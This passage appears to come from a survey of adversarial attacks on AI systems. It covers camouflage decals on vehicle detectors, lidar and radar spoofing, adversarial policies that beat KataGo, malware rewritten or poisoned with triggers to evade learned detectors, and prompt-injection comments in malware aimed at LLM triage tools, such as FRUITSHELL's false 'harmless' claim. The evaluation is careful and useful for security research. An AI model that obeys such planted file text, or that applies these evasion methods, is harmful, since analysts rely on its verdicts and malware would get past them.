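In Woo and Lee's digital tests, a random pattern on the roof lowered average precision from 56.22% to 20.01%, about 72% of the drop that the designed patch caused. Their outdoor tests had no such control, so although the roof patch clearly lowered the detector's confidence, it is unknown how much of the reduction a plain sheet of paper would have produced.

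Shrestha and colleagues paired every attack in their simulation with an unoptimised decal of the same size. The table gives the share of vehicles that four of their models no longer detected with the printable-colour decal in place.

| Model | Type | Designed decal | Ordinary decal of the same size |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLabv3-R101 | segmentation | 76.8% | 17.3% |
| SegFormer-B0 | segmentation | 12.7% | 0.1% |
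| RetinaNet | detector | 5.1% | 3.4% |
| FCOS | detector | 5.3% | 4.9% |

Across the four detectors tested, an ordinary decal accounted for between about a third and nine tenths of the effect. The decal's design clearly mattered for the two segmentation models, but for FCOS, putting any decal on the vehicle produced nearly all of the apparent success. A success rate against a detector therefore means little unless the researchers also report a control.

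### A printed test that found no transfer

Shrestha and colleagues then printed their decal and stuck it on two die-cast model vehicles. Small models can stand in for large vehicles because an object's length in a picture depends on its real length divided by its distance. A model at one-twentieth scale, photographed from one-twentieth of the distance, fills as many pixels as the full-size vehicle. The researchers took 24 pairs of photographs, with the decal in one photograph of each pair and not in the other, and 21 pairs corresponded to heights within the range of their simulation.

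The detector found the vehicle in all 21 of these pairs, with and without the decal. No successes in 21 independent trials give an upper limit, at 95% confidence, of

$$1 - 0.05^{1/21} \approx 0.133 .$$

The simulated success rate for similar views was 0.121, which is below this limit. At that rate, a test of 21 independent pairs would produce no successes about 7% of the time. So although the experiment detected no transfer, it can't show that the decal works worse in print than in simulation.

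Even the limit of 0.133 is probably too low, because the 21 pairs came from only seven camera positions. If each position counts as one trial, the limit rises to about 0.35. One of the three excluded pairs produced a success at a height below the simulated range, which fits the finding that decals work best from close up. Shrestha and colleagues warn that their limit doesn't apply to full-size vehicles outdoors, where paint, air and the movement of the aircraft may change the result.

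The two studies' results differ by more than chance would explain. Woo and Lee's roof patch cut the detector's confidence by at least 65% in the street tests. In the study by Shrestha and colleagues, confidence fell by only 0.024 on average, and one camera position accounted for most of that. But their decal had to resemble an ordinary cargo design and work against a segmentation model as well as a detector. Woo and Lee's patch only had to defeat YOLOv3 and didn't have to look ordinary, although they favoured smooth, printable patterns.

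Earlier work is also divided. Shrestha and colleagues report that Du and colleagues (2022) put patches on and near real cars and found that the attack transferred to an overhead detector, while Hartnett and colleagues found such attacks much harder than previous work had implied. Woo and Lee's table of outdoor results cites Du and colleagues as its source, so the two positive results may rest on the same recordings and shouldn't count as independent confirmation. At ground level, where the target fills more of the picture, the evidence for transfer is older and broader, and includes printed glasses frames that misled face recognition and a printed patch that hid a person from a detector.

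An attacker can also repaint the whole vehicle. Fang, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing*, trained an image generator to recolour vehicles so that they blend into a scene and lower a detector's confidence. One version copies the immediate surroundings, so a moving vehicle would need constant repainting. The other copies something common throughout the scene, such as blue sky for an aircraft, and can stay the same as the vehicle moves. The attack reduced a standard detection score by more than 38% on edited pictures. Fang and colleagues describe the transfer to physical objects as promising, but the 38% figure does not measure how well a painted vehicle would hide.

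### False lidar and radar returns

Many self-driving cars also use lidar, which measures distance with pulses of laser light. The sensor fires a pulse, waits a time $\tau$ for the echo and calculates the distance as

$$r = \frac{c\,\tau}{2},$$

where $c$ is the speed of light. An echo after 200 nanoseconds means an object 30 m away. Millions of such measurements form a cloud of points, in which a model looks for cars and people. Yan and Yin (2025), in *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving*, list this among the driving tasks that adversarial examples threaten.

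The sensor can't easily distinguish the echo of its own pulse from a similar pulse from someone else. An attacker who fires a laser at the right moment can therefore make the sensor register a point where there is nothing. Enough of these points can form the outline of a vehicle, which the model then correctly recognises.

Timing is the attacker's main difficulty. Suppose an attacker stands 30 m from the sensor and wants a false obstacle to appear 10 m from it. The false echo must arrive 67 nanoseconds after the sensor fires, but light takes 100 nanoseconds to travel 30 m. The attacker must therefore fire 33 nanoseconds before the sensor does, which requires predicting its next pulse. A sensor that randomly varies the interval between pulses makes that prediction much harder.

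In 2019 Yulong Cao and colleagues reported that false points in the sensor data made the detector in Baidu's Apollo driving software see an obstacle in about 75% of attempts. An attacker can also hide a real object by replacing its true echoes with false ones that the sensor discards as too close to be real. In 2023 another team led by Cao tested this on a moving vehicle and removed at least 90% of an obstacle's points in 92.7% of attempts.

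These results depend heavily on the sensor. Takami Sato and colleagues tested nine lidars in 2024 and found that the earlier method of hiding objects did not work on newer designs, although a method they developed did. Randomly timed lidar pulses stop an attacker from drawing a precise shape, but the attacker can still drown out real echoes with a rapid stream of pulses, without predicting when the sensor will fire.

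Radar has a similar weakness. A typical car radar sends a radio wave whose frequency rises steadily, and calculates an object's distance from the difference between the frequency of the echo and the frequency being sent. An attacker who sends a matching wave with a chosen delay makes an object appear at a false distance, and a small shift in frequency gives it a false speed. Camera images of an empty road can reveal the contradiction, but the car's software then has to determine which sensor is right.

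## Opponents that beat superhuman Go programs

An attacker can defeat some AI systems without altering anything they perceive. In a game, an opponent's moves help create the positions a system has to judge, so an opponent can use unusual moves to steer it into positions it misjudges. An adversarial policy is a strategy trained to do this to a particular opponent. Early adversarial policies worked against simulated robots, which may have been vulnerable because they were less capable than people. Later ones beat KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go better than any human, so lack of skill can't explain its defeats.

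### How KataGo chooses a move

Go players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid and try to surround territory. Touching stones of one colour form a group. The empty points next to a group are its liberties, and the opponent captures the group by filling them all.

David Wu, who published KataGo in 2019, explains how it works in Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*. A neural network takes the board position and outputs a list of plausible moves and each player's chance of winning. A search then tries out the promising moves, uses the network to evaluate the resulting positions, and revises the first estimate. Search is measured in visits, roughly the number of positions examined for each move. KataGo learns by playing against itself. Because the network plays better with search than without it, Wu trains the network to predict the moves that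 the search chose, which makes the next round of searches stronger.

In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo two games to one, according to The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026). But he had studied the program for months and received a two-stone handicap in each game, which Korea JoongAng Daily's *‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match* values at about 18 points. Shin said he still couldn't be confident of beating it consistently with that handicap.

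### Training an opponent against a frozen copy

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained programs to beat KataGo using only legal moves. They had grey-box access, which meant they could run KataGo's network on any position but did not use its weights. Their method had four main parts:

1. They gave the adversary a network with random weights, so it started with no knowledge of Go.
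2. The adversary played many games against a frozen copy of KataGo. It learned only from its own turns, because the aim was to beat KataGo and not to imitate it.
3. When the adversary searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.
4. Its first opponents were early, weak versions of KataGo. Once it was winning often enough, the researchers moved it on to a stronger version or allowed KataGo more search.

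The first adversary tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the computer scoring rules. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. After the researchers added a rule against early passing, the same adversary lost all 1,000 games. A new adversary trained against the patched program exploited a different weakness, which the unpatched KataGo also had.

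| KataGo's search per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 visits | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million visits | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million visits | 50 | 72% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo at 4,096 visits is already much stronger than the best human players. At 10 million visits, KataGo takes over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. The adversary played only 50 games against that setting, so its true win rate could be from about 58% to 84%, but it still probably wins more often than it loses.

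The adversary beats KataGo, which beats professionals, yet the adversary is a very weak player that even amateurs beat. Its wins therefore reveal a specific flaw in KataGo rather than greater skill at Go.

A player's rating reflects results against ordinary opponents. Exploitability measures how badly a player does against the opponent best suited to beating it:

$$\text{exploitability}(v) = \max_{a} u(a, v) - u^{*}.$$

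Here $v$ is the player under attack, and $u(a, v)$ is the expected score of an opponent $a$ against it, with 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. $u^{*}$ is the best score any opponent could expect against a perfect player, which is one half if the players take each colour equally often. A win rate of 97.3% therefore puts KataGo's exploitability at $0.973 - 0.5 = 0.473$ or more, out of a possible 0.5. Go has about $10^{172}$ possible positions, too many to calculate the highest score an opponent could expect, so an adversary's win rate gives only a lower limit on KataGo's exploitability.

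### A ring of stones

The winning strategy depends on a cyclic group, which is a closed ring of stones. The adversary builds a small group, and KataGo surrounds it with a ring. The adversary then surrounds the ring from outside and captures it. Wang and colleagues found that for most of the game, KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at more than 99%. The estimate often fell sharply only one move before the capture.

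Nobody has fully explained the error. In a comment on the online essay *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*, KataGo's developer suggested that the network had learned to pass liberty counts from one stone to the next. This method would be easy to learn because each layer of the network mainly combines information from neighbouring points. He estimated that it would work in more than 99.9% of cases, but in a ring of stones a count could travel around the ring and include the same liberties twice. He was more than 70% confident that this kind of network, together with a lack of training examples, was the main reason for the error.

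Self-play does little to correct a mistake that rarely matters in ordinary games. If rings of stones decided one training game in 10,000 and the network misjudged every one, correcting the error would change the result of at most 0.01% of training games, so the error would have very little effect on training. But an adversary can create a ring in every game.

More search makes the attack succeed less often but does not stop it. Playing the moves out would eventually lead to the capture, but KataGo uses the same network to choose which moves to explore and to evaluate the results. If the network rates the ring as safe, the search gives few visits to moves that would save it. The number of positions to search also grows rapidly with each move ahead. A search that tried three moves at every turn would need about $3^d$ positions to look $d$ moves ahead, so 4,096 visits would reach about 8 moves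 and 10 million only about 15. KataGo's search is selective and can follow some lines further, but it is subject to the same rapid growth.

### Other programs and human players

Without retraining, the adversary won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. These rates are low partly because the adversary still used KataGo's network to predict its opponents' replies.

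Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and an amateur player, learned the strategy by studying the adversary's games and then used it without a computer's help. Pelrine won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public Go server, and also won after giving it a nine-stone handicap. Shin, a far stronger player, had needed a two-stone handicap in his own favour to win by ordinary play. Pelrine also beat KataGo and Leela Zero when each used 100,000 visits per move. Other people have since used cyclic attacks to beat several more programs, including FineArt, whose code is not public.

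### Three defences and new attackers

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 with a mild form of the adversarial training used for image classifiers, starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions in which a cyclic attack was under way. The original adversary then lost all 50 games against a May 2023 network that used only 32 visits. But the weakness remained. After Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further against the newer networks, it won 47% of 400 games against the same network at 4,096 visits.

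In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence on later KataGo networks, tried two other defences, and trained new adversaries against each.

The researchers developed two defences of their own. The first took nine rounds. In each round, they trained KataGo with 18% of its games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself, then trained the adversary to beat the improved KataGo. For the second defence, they built a new Go program with a vision transformer, a type of network that can directly relate distant parts of the board. If local processing were the only cause of the cyclic error, this program should have avoided it.

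| Defence | New adversary's method | Defender's visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added positions, KataGo of December 2023 | "gift" | 512 | 91% |
| Added positions, KataGo of December 2023 | cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| Added positions, KataGo of May 2024 | cyclic | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | cyclic, trained separately | 512 | 81% |
| The same | the same adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
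| The same | cyclic, from the final round | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences made attacks harder. After the nine rounds, extra search nearly stopped the separately trained adversary. But the adversary from the final round still won 42% of games against the defender at a very strong setting, and training it took only 26% as much computation as training the defender. The transformer result also rules out KataGo's usual network design as the sole cause. The transformer program was weaker than KataGo, though, and played at about the level of top humans with 32,768 visits.

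Every attack in the table was cyclic except the "gift" attack. In that attack, KataGo needlessly lets the adversary capture two stones and then needs to capture one in return, but a rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids that move. KataGo makes this mistake even though its network receives information about which moves the rule forbids. The gift attack worked less well than the cyclic ones when KataGo used more search.

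The cyclic attacks differed in the size of the ring and in the shape of the stones inside it. People find all the versions about equally easy to defend against, and a novice can learn how. The programs learned to defend against the versions they had trained on, but not against cyclic attacks in general. Tseng and colleagues therefore suggest training on a much wider range of attacks, but finding them takes a lot of computation. In the nine-round experiment, training the adversaries took 18 times as much computation as training the defenders.

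### Results from 2025 and 2026

A network that mixes transformer layers with conventional ones appears to recognise rings better. Ju, Wu and colleagues, in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2025), tested such a network on 24 recorded games by the original adversary. By their measure, the probability of a successful attack fell from 70.44% for a conventional network to 23.91% for the mixed one. But the adversary could not adapt, and both earlier patches had also worked well under that condition.

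In the interview, published in March 2026, Wu said that KataGo now correctly evaluates the vast majority of the positions it used to get wrong, but he called the underlying problem "still unsolved". Rings can combine with different numbers of liberties, eye shapes and neighbouring groups in far too many ways for the training data to cover them all.

KataGo has since gained stronger transformer networks. *Transformers are here*, a notice from the Go analysis company AI Sensei, reports that they make fewer misreadings in complicated fights. That is an improvement in ordinary play, and no published study appears to have tested a newly trained adversary against these networks. The earlier transformer's losses are a reason not to assume the new ones are safe.

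### From average skill to the worst case

Go should favour the defender. Its rules are exact, the program receives the board position without sensor noise, and the attacker can make only legal moves. Image recognition can involve a conflict between accuracy on ordinary inputs and accuracy on adversarial ones, but Go doesn't, because a perfect player would do well against every opponent. Self-play also trains the program constantly against a strong opponent. If great skill and simple defences don't make a system reliable under these conditions, there is little reason to expect them to be enough on a battlefield or a public road.

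But the results don't prove that every highly skilled system has a weakness that is easy to find. The programs in these experiments learned in similar ways, mostly by self-play, and Wang and colleagues concede that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. There is some evidence from another game, Overcooked, in which two players cook together. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) tested a program trained on it by self-play. The program scored 240 with a copy of itself but only 4.6 with an adversarial partner, even though the method was designed to exclude partners that simply sabotage the game. This shows that self-play can prepare a program very badly for unfamiliar partners, but Overcooked is much simpler than Go.

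The attackers also had advantages that a real opponent may lack. They could play as many games as their computing budget allowed against a target that never changed, and look up its network's response to any position. Training the main cyclic adversary took 2,223 days of graphics-processor time, spread across many machines. A military opponent might get only a few encounters with a system, taking losses in each, and the system's operators could update it between them. Tseng and colleagues suggest a similar defence for Go, in which the program keeps learning while the attacker searches for a weakness.

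Keeping the target secret would not remove the danger, because adversarial policies, like altered pictures, can work against systems other than the one they were developed on. People beat FineArt with a strategy discovered on an open program.

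## Malware rewritten to pass learned detectors

Older antivirus products search for signatures, patterns taken from malware that somebody has already analysed, so they often miss new variants. Many products now include a learned detector, a classifier trained on examples of malicious and harmless programs, which can recognise malware that nobody has seen before. But malware authors can rewrite a program almost however they like, as long as it still runs and does its harm. Researchers have rewritten malware to get past learned detectors, in some tests nearly every time.

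### How a detector scores a program

A detector first turns a program into features, a list of numbers that describe it. Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025), in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, distinguish two ways of doing this. Static analysis reads the file without running it. The features may include text in the file and the program's imports, which are the operating-system functions it declares it will use. This is quick and takes few resources, but a malware author can hide part of a file's content. Dynamic analysis runs the program in a sandbox, an isolated test computer, and records what it does. This takes more time and equipment, and some malware checks for a sandbox and behaves harmlessly if it finds one.

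The model combines the features $x$ into a score $f(x)$, and the detector raises an alarm if the score reaches a threshold $\tau$. The detection rate is the share of malicious programs that trigger an alarm, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless programs that do. Lowering the threshold raises both, so a detection rate means little without the false-alarm rate. *Game-Theoretic Malware Detection* (2020) warns that some tools find a lot of malware only because they are too sensitive. It cites a test on harmless files with deliberately obscured code, in which about a quarter of the tools flagged more than 70% of the files they scanned.

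Operators usually fix the false-alarm rate first and then compare detection rates. *RS-Del* (2023) gives less than 0.1% to 1% as the typical range.

### Changing features and changing programs

An attacker can change a picture's colour values directly, because the result is still a picture. The same attack on a malware detector's features produces only a list of numbers, and there may be no working program that matches it. For example, a gradient attack might remove the feature that shows network access, but a password stealer needs network access to send out the passwords.

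A feature-space attack changes only the list of features, while a problem-space attack changes the real program. *REPLICANT* (McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues, 2026) lists four conditions for a problem-space attack. The attacker must be able to make the changes in practice, the program must keep its harmful behaviour, it should look plausible to someone who inspects it, and the changes must survive any processing before the analysis.

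Attackers usually meet these conditions by adding harmless material and removing nothing. Suppose each feature $x_i$ is 1 if present and 0 if absent, and the detector adds up the weights $w_i$ of the features that are present. An attacker who can only add features can lower the score to

$$\sum_{i:\,x_i=1} w_i \;+\; \sum_{i:\,x_i=0} \min(w_i,\,0).$$

The first sum is the program's original score. The second covers every feature the program lacks that the detector counts as a sign of harmlessness. Suppose a malicious program scores 3 points above the threshold, and 20 absent features each have a weight of −0.2. Adding 16 of them lowers the score by 3.2, so the program passes with all its malicious features still present.

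Changes to a picture usually have to be small to escape notice, but Gimenez and colleagues point out that changes to malware don't, because the victim never looks at the program's bytes.

In 2019 researchers at the security company Skylight Cyber used this weakness against CylancePROTECT, a commercial product that relied on a learned model. They added text from a video game to 384 malicious files and reported that nearly 90% then evaded detection. Cylance replied that the method bypassed only one component of the product in certain circumstances, and issued a fix.

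### Disguise by added imports

Static detectors remain vulnerable to material added to malware. Dautartas, Kurasova and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Look Benign*, trained a detector on 3,799 Windows programs to tell malware from five kinds of harmless software, such as office and multimedia programs. Their attacker knew which features the detector used and had similar training data, but not its weights. For each malicious program, a classifier picked the kind of harmless software that the program's imports most resembled. A second model then chose imports to add to strengthen the resemblance.

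The table compares these imports with the most common ones in the chosen category and with random ones. It gives the share of malware that the detector still caught, averaged over 20 runs.

| Imports added | Chosen by the model | Most common in the category | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 87.5% | 87.5% | 87.5% |
| 5 | 75.0% | 83.7% | 87.2% |
| 20 | 30.0% | 69.0% | 87.2% |
| 50 | 5.4% | 49.5% | 85.3% |

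Adding random imports had almost no effect, so success depended on which imports were added, not just how many. When the model added 20 imports, the detector classified 99% of the programs that evaded detection as the intended kind of software. The detector chose the most probable of six classes instead of using a threshold set for a fixed false-alarm rate, so these figures don't show how a detector tuned for a company would perform.

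The results in the table come from changes to feature lists, but the researchers also added 50 imports to each of ten real malicious files and submitted them to VirusTotal, which scans files with about 71 antivirus engines. On average, 48.7 engines flagged the original files and 22.3 flagged the altered ones. At least 12 engines still flagged each altered file.

The drop is large for an attack that the researchers had not designed against any of those engines. But ten files are a small sample, and the comparison lacks a control, such as the same files with 50 random imports. Rebuilding a file changes its bytes, which can defeat some signatures regardless of which imports are added, so the choice of imports may explain only part of the drop.

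### Disguise by added behaviour

A behavioural detector is harder to fool because the program has to produce the misleading features while it runs. *Tarallo* (Digregorio, Maccarrone and colleagues, 2024) presents a system of the same name that attacks detectors that read a program's sequence of API calls, the requests it makes to the operating system. The system uses gradients to find where an extra harmless call would most mislead the detector, then changes the program to make those calls as well as its original ones.

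On recorded sequences, the attack succeeded 97% to 99% of the time when the attacker had the detector's weights. It needed about 27 to 30 extra calls on average, compared with more than 200 for an earlier method.

Running the altered programs gave less reliable results. The same malware can make different calls each time it runs, depending on factors like the network and what else the computer is doing, so calls planned for one run may come at the wrong point in the next. The researchers tried planning the added calls from the longest of several recordings, and from all the recordings together.

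Their headline success rate of up to 99% on real programs comes from 72 successes in 73 runs, with the attack planned from the longest recording. Those programs had only a few kinds of call available for the attack, which could lengthen the sequence by at most 5%. Across programs with any number of available calls, the attack succeeded 60% of the time with the longest recording and 87% with all the recordings, under the same 5% limit.

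The researchers then tested the altered programs on a second detector, which the attacker had never seen.

| False-alarm rate | Detection rate before the attack | Evasion, planned from the longest recording | Evasion, planned from all recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.0% | 95.8% | 47.0% | 57.9% |
| 17.8% | 97.1% | 48.9% | 63.4% |
| 32.5% | 99.2% | 49.8% | 50.9% |

The attack clearly transfers, but few companies would accept false alarms on a tenth of their harmless programs. The second detector's designers recommended a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, but at that setting it failed to identify the original malware in this experiment, so the researchers could not measure evasion. The altered malware kept its original behaviour in 89% of cases. Digregorio and colleagues consider this a lower limit, because some differences may have come from normal variation between runs.

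### Many attempts with a weak attack

An attacker with a low success rate can make many variants of the same program, because only one has to pass, just as a false road sign has to fool a car only once. If each of $n$ variants independently evades the detector with probability $p$, the chance that at least one does is again $1 - (1-p)^n$.

A detector that stops 95% of variants ($p = 0.05$) has a $1 - 0.95^{60} \approx 0.954$ chance of missing at least one of 60 variants ($n = 60$). If the detector improves until $p$ is 0.01, the attacker needs 299 variants for a 95% chance of getting at least one through, which an automated tool can still easily generate.

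Variants of the same malicious program rarely have independent chances of evading a detector. If 5% of malicious programs were easy to disguise and every variant of the others failed, an attacker who made 60 variants of one randomly chosen program would still have only a 5% chance of success.

How many attempts an attacker gets also depends on where they make them. Someone with a private copy of the detector can test all 60 variants without anyone noticing. If the attacker sends them to a monitored network instead, about 57 will raise an alarm. If the operator blocks the attacker at the first alarm, the attack succeeds only if the first variant passes, which has a 5% chance.

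### REPLICANT

REPLICANT, a system that McFadden and colleagues published in August 2026, uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards and penalties, to get Android malware past detectors. At each step, it either adds a piece of code from a harmless app or submits the altered app to the detector. It gets a large reward if the app passes and loses a point for each addition and each detection, so it learns to succeed with few additions and few detections.

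REPLICANT trains on a substitute detector. It receives only a pass or fail result for each app from the real target. This training produces a policy, a rule for choosing the next step, which an attacker can reuse on other malware and detectors.

The researchers used seven types of detector and three sets of features, and allowed 20 submissions per app. They counted only malware that every detector had caught before any changes, so the success rates below apply only to that malware.

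| Attack | Success when the substitute was of the same type as the target | Success across all 1,764 combinations |
|---|---|---|
| REPLICANT | 96.6% | 78.8% |
| Best earlier Android attack tested | 77.7% | 65.2% |
| Random choices with the same code pieces | 62.6% | 59.4% |

Much of REPLICANT's success must come from the supply of harmless code and the 20 attempts, because random choices succeeded so often. The learned policy adds about 19 percentage points across all combinations. Success fell to 43.3% when the researchers instead prepared each app on the substitute and submitted only the finished version to the target.

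They also used REPLICANT for adversarial training. In each of 15 rounds, they trained a new attacker with full access to the detector, added the apps that evaded detection to the training data, and retrained the detector. Afterwards, this kind of attacker succeeded 9.9% of the time on average, and a different white-box attack succeeded 16.3% of the time.

The hardened detectors performed worse on ordinary apps. Their average F1 score, which combines the detection rate with the share of alarms that are correct, fell from 80.4 to 74.8 out of 100 in the first month of testing.

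The protection also depended on which pieces of code the attacker could add. In another experiment, the researchers hardened the detectors using only half the pieces. An attacker limited to the same half succeeded 8.7% of the time, but one with all the pieces succeeded 91.3%. The hardened Go programs had a similar weakness.

Malware detectors also become less accurate as software changes. Detectors that were never updated had an average F1 score of only 26.7 over three years. Monthly updates with 400 newly labelled apps raised it to 49.8, but a white-box attacker still succeeded 98.2% of the time. Adding new adversarial apps to each update cut the attacker's success rate to 0.6% and left the F1 score almost unchanged at 49.0. But the attacker's policy never changed, so the test doesn't show how the updated detectors would perform against an attacker who also retrained.

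### Detectors that additions cannot fool

Another possible defence is to give the simple detector no negative weights. The second sum in its formula is then zero, and no addition can lower the score. A detector is monotone if increasing a feature never lowers the score.

Gimenez and colleagues proved when this makes a detector robust. Let $\phi(P)$ be the features of a program $P$, and suppose that none of the changes available to the attacker can lower any feature. If the attacker turns $P$ into $P'$, then $\phi(P) \le \phi(P')$ for every feature. If a monotone detector has already caught $P$, then

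$$f(\phi(P')) \ge f(\phi(P)) \ge \tau,$$

so it catches $P'$ too, however much the attacker adds. Randomised smoothing can also protect malware detectors, and *RS-Del* does this by randomly deleting parts of the input. But its certificate covers only a limited number of edits.

The proof fails if additions can lower a feature's value. Adding text to a file can't reduce the number of suspicious words, but it can reduce their share of all the words. If 10 of 100 words are suspicious, adding 900 harmless words cuts the share from 10% to 1%. Gimenez and colleagues therefore chose 40 features that are hard to lower without the program's source code. An attacker who has the source code may be able to lower some of them, in which case the guarantee no longer holds.

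Detection was measured by AUC, the probability that a random malicious file scores higher than a random harmless one. Guessing gives 50%. Robustness was measured by running eight attacks on 200 malicious files that the detector had caught, then counting the files that no attack could disguise. The boosted trees in the table are models that combine many small decision trees.

| Detector | Features | AUC | Robustness |
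|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary boosted trees | 40 chosen by hand | 92.3% | 99.0% |
| Monotone boosted trees | 40 chosen by hand | 76.2% | 100% |
| Ordinary boosted trees | standard set of several thousand | 97.5% | 75.0% |
| Monotone boosted trees | standard set | 92.7% | 73.5% |
| ERDALT | standard set | 93.0% | 96.0% |

With the hand-picked features, the guarantee lowered AUC by 16 points, and the ordinary trees resisted nearly every attack without it. Most of the practical benefit therefore came from the choice of features. With the standard set, the monotone trees were no more robust than the ordinary ones, because adding content to a file can lower the values of many of those features.

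ERDALT, the researchers' compromise, learns from examples of attacks how to combine fragile features into more reliable ones. For example, an attacker may be able to replace one system call with an equivalent. This lowers the count of the first call but leaves the total for both unchanged, so the total is a more reliable feature. ERDALT is not certified against kinds of change missing from its examples. It was also not clearly better than adversarial training, which reached a similar robustness of about 95% with an AUC of up to 97.6%.

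AUC covers all thresholds, so none of these figures gives the detection rate at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. The loss at that setting could be much larger or smaller.

Monotone detectors are also less suitable when an attacker can delete material. *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* (2019) found that monotone detectors had the best proven robustness against insertions into malicious PDF files, but that models trained to resist both insertions and deletions did better against unrestricted attacks.

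### Attacks on drift detection

Some operators add a drift detector, which looks for programs unlike the training data so that an analyst can check them. An attacker then has to make malware look harmless without making it look unusual. *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (Yang, Lie and Papernot, 2026) tested attacks on two such tools, CADE and Transcendent. In most experiments, the analyst checked the 500 most unusual programs out of about 6,200 Windows files or 4,100 Android apps. The attacker knew a tenth of the training data and applied the same change to all the malware.

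Larger changes worked better against the classifier alone. On Windows files, success rose from about 78% with the smallest changes to 100% with the largest. With CADE added, larger changes could make the combined attack less successful. CADE groups similar programs and measures how far a new one is from the centre of each group. A large change could push malware past the group of harmless programs into a region unlike any real software.

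Transcendent measures how far a program lies from the boundary between malicious and harmless programs. Malware pushed far onto the harmless side could therefore look like a typical harmless program, and large changes designed against an ordinary classifier worked better against Transcendent than against CADE.

The researchers also poisoned the detectors' retraining data by adding harmless programs that carried a trigger. In one test on Windows files, 100 of these programs were enough to get all malware with the trigger past the classifier when it was used without CADE. When CADE was also in use, adding more poisoned programs could make the attack less successful. CADE's model has to keep the poisoned programs distinguishable from each other, and a small model runs out of room near the centre of the harmless group, so it places programs with the trigger further out. In one experiment, increasing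 the number of poisoned programs from 100 to 1,000 raised the malware's average distance from that centre from 1.15 to 2.33, but with a larger model the distance hardly changed.

These results suggest that drift detection makes an attacker's choices harder but does not rule out success. The experiments changed feature lists instead of real programs, although the researchers allowed only changes they considered possible without breaking a file. For Windows, only 17 of 2,381 features could be changed.

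### What monitoring can catch after a file has passed

Malware that passes a file scan still has to act. Ransomware must encrypt files, and a password stealer must collect passwords and send them somewhere. Dautartas and colleagues note that monitoring system calls, network traffic and running processes may still catch malware disguised by added imports, although they did not test this.

Tarallo's results show that extra calls can mislead a learned behavioural detector too. But the malware still makes its original calls, and a rule written to detect a harmful act directly may still catch them. For instance, if a program encrypts thousands of documents within minutes, the documents are still encrypted even if it makes harmless calls in between. Digregorio and colleagues also propose removing calls that have no real effect before the detector analyses the sequence.

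A sandbox can miss malware that waits before acting. The Tarallo experiments ran each program for at most five minutes, and malware could easily stay inactive for longer. Monitoring on the user's computer can continue as long as the program runs, but it detects a harmful act only once the act has begun. By then, the malware may already have encrypted some files or stolen some passwords. If it has gained enough control of the computer, it may also be able to switch the monitoring off.

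## Malware that carries text aimed at AI analysts

Some security tools now use a language model to judge whether a suspicious file is malicious. Malware authors have responded by putting text in their files for the model to read, which is a form of prompt injection. One sentence may be enough to mislead a language model, while fooling a feature-based detector usually takes many well-chosen additions. *Ignore all instructions and read this blog* (Fetterman, 2026) reports tests by Cisco Talos, a threat research group, in which the most effective texts helped the attacker about a third of the time. Attackers have used the method in real operations, but there is little public evidence that it has got malware past a working product.

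### How the question and the file reach the model together

Triage is the first sorting of suspicious files, to decide which ones need closer examination. A tool that uses a language model for triage typically works in four steps:

1. It extracts readable material from the file. For a script, this is the source code. For a compiled program, it includes any readable text and a rough reconstruction of the source code.
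2. It combines this material with the analyst's question, such as whether the file is malicious and what it does.
3. The model reads all of it and writes an answer.
4. An analyst or another program uses the answer to release the file, block it or examine it further.

Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) describes how these tools developed. Early ones explained reconstructed code, sometimes within seconds. Later ones let a general-purpose model such as OpenAI's o3 operate the analyst's own software, sometimes with permission to run commands on a computer. A model with that permission could do more damage by following an attacker's instructions than by giving a wrong verdict.

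The weakness comes from the second step, because a language model receives the analyst's question and the file as one continuous sequence of text. The tool can put labels around the file's contents, but the labels are also text, so a malware author can imitate them. Training makes a model more likely to follow the analyst than the file, but doesn't guarantee it. *GuardBreaker* (2026), from the Slovak security company ESET, describes the lack of a dependable boundary between trusted instructions and untrusted content as an architectural weakness in today's language models.

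The computer that runs the malware doesn't have this problem. Most programming languages allow comments, which are notes for human readers that the computer skips. An attacker can write anything in a comment without changing what the program does, so comments are much easier to add than misleading system calls.

### Requests for a harmless verdict

The simplest approach is to tell the model that the file is harmless. Fetterman traces it to FRUITSHELL, a short script from early 2025 that gives an attacker remote control of a computer. Its author added two comment lines telling AI systems that they need not analyse the file because it only generated prime numbers, although the script contains no code for doing so.

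In the 15 months after FRUITSHELL first appeared on VirusTotal, Talos found its comment, word for word, in nine other scripts from at least four sources. None of the nine was a version of FRUITSHELL, and some were much more complex. Recorded Future's *AI Malware* describes FRUITSHELL as a script for penetration testers, whom organisations hire to attack their own systems. Help Net Security's *Researchers uncover malware that uses AI to choose its next move* (2026) similarly reports that Talos traced one evasion text to an instructor who teaches simulated attacks. That text appeared in unrelated malware within 12 months of its first confirmed use in the wild.

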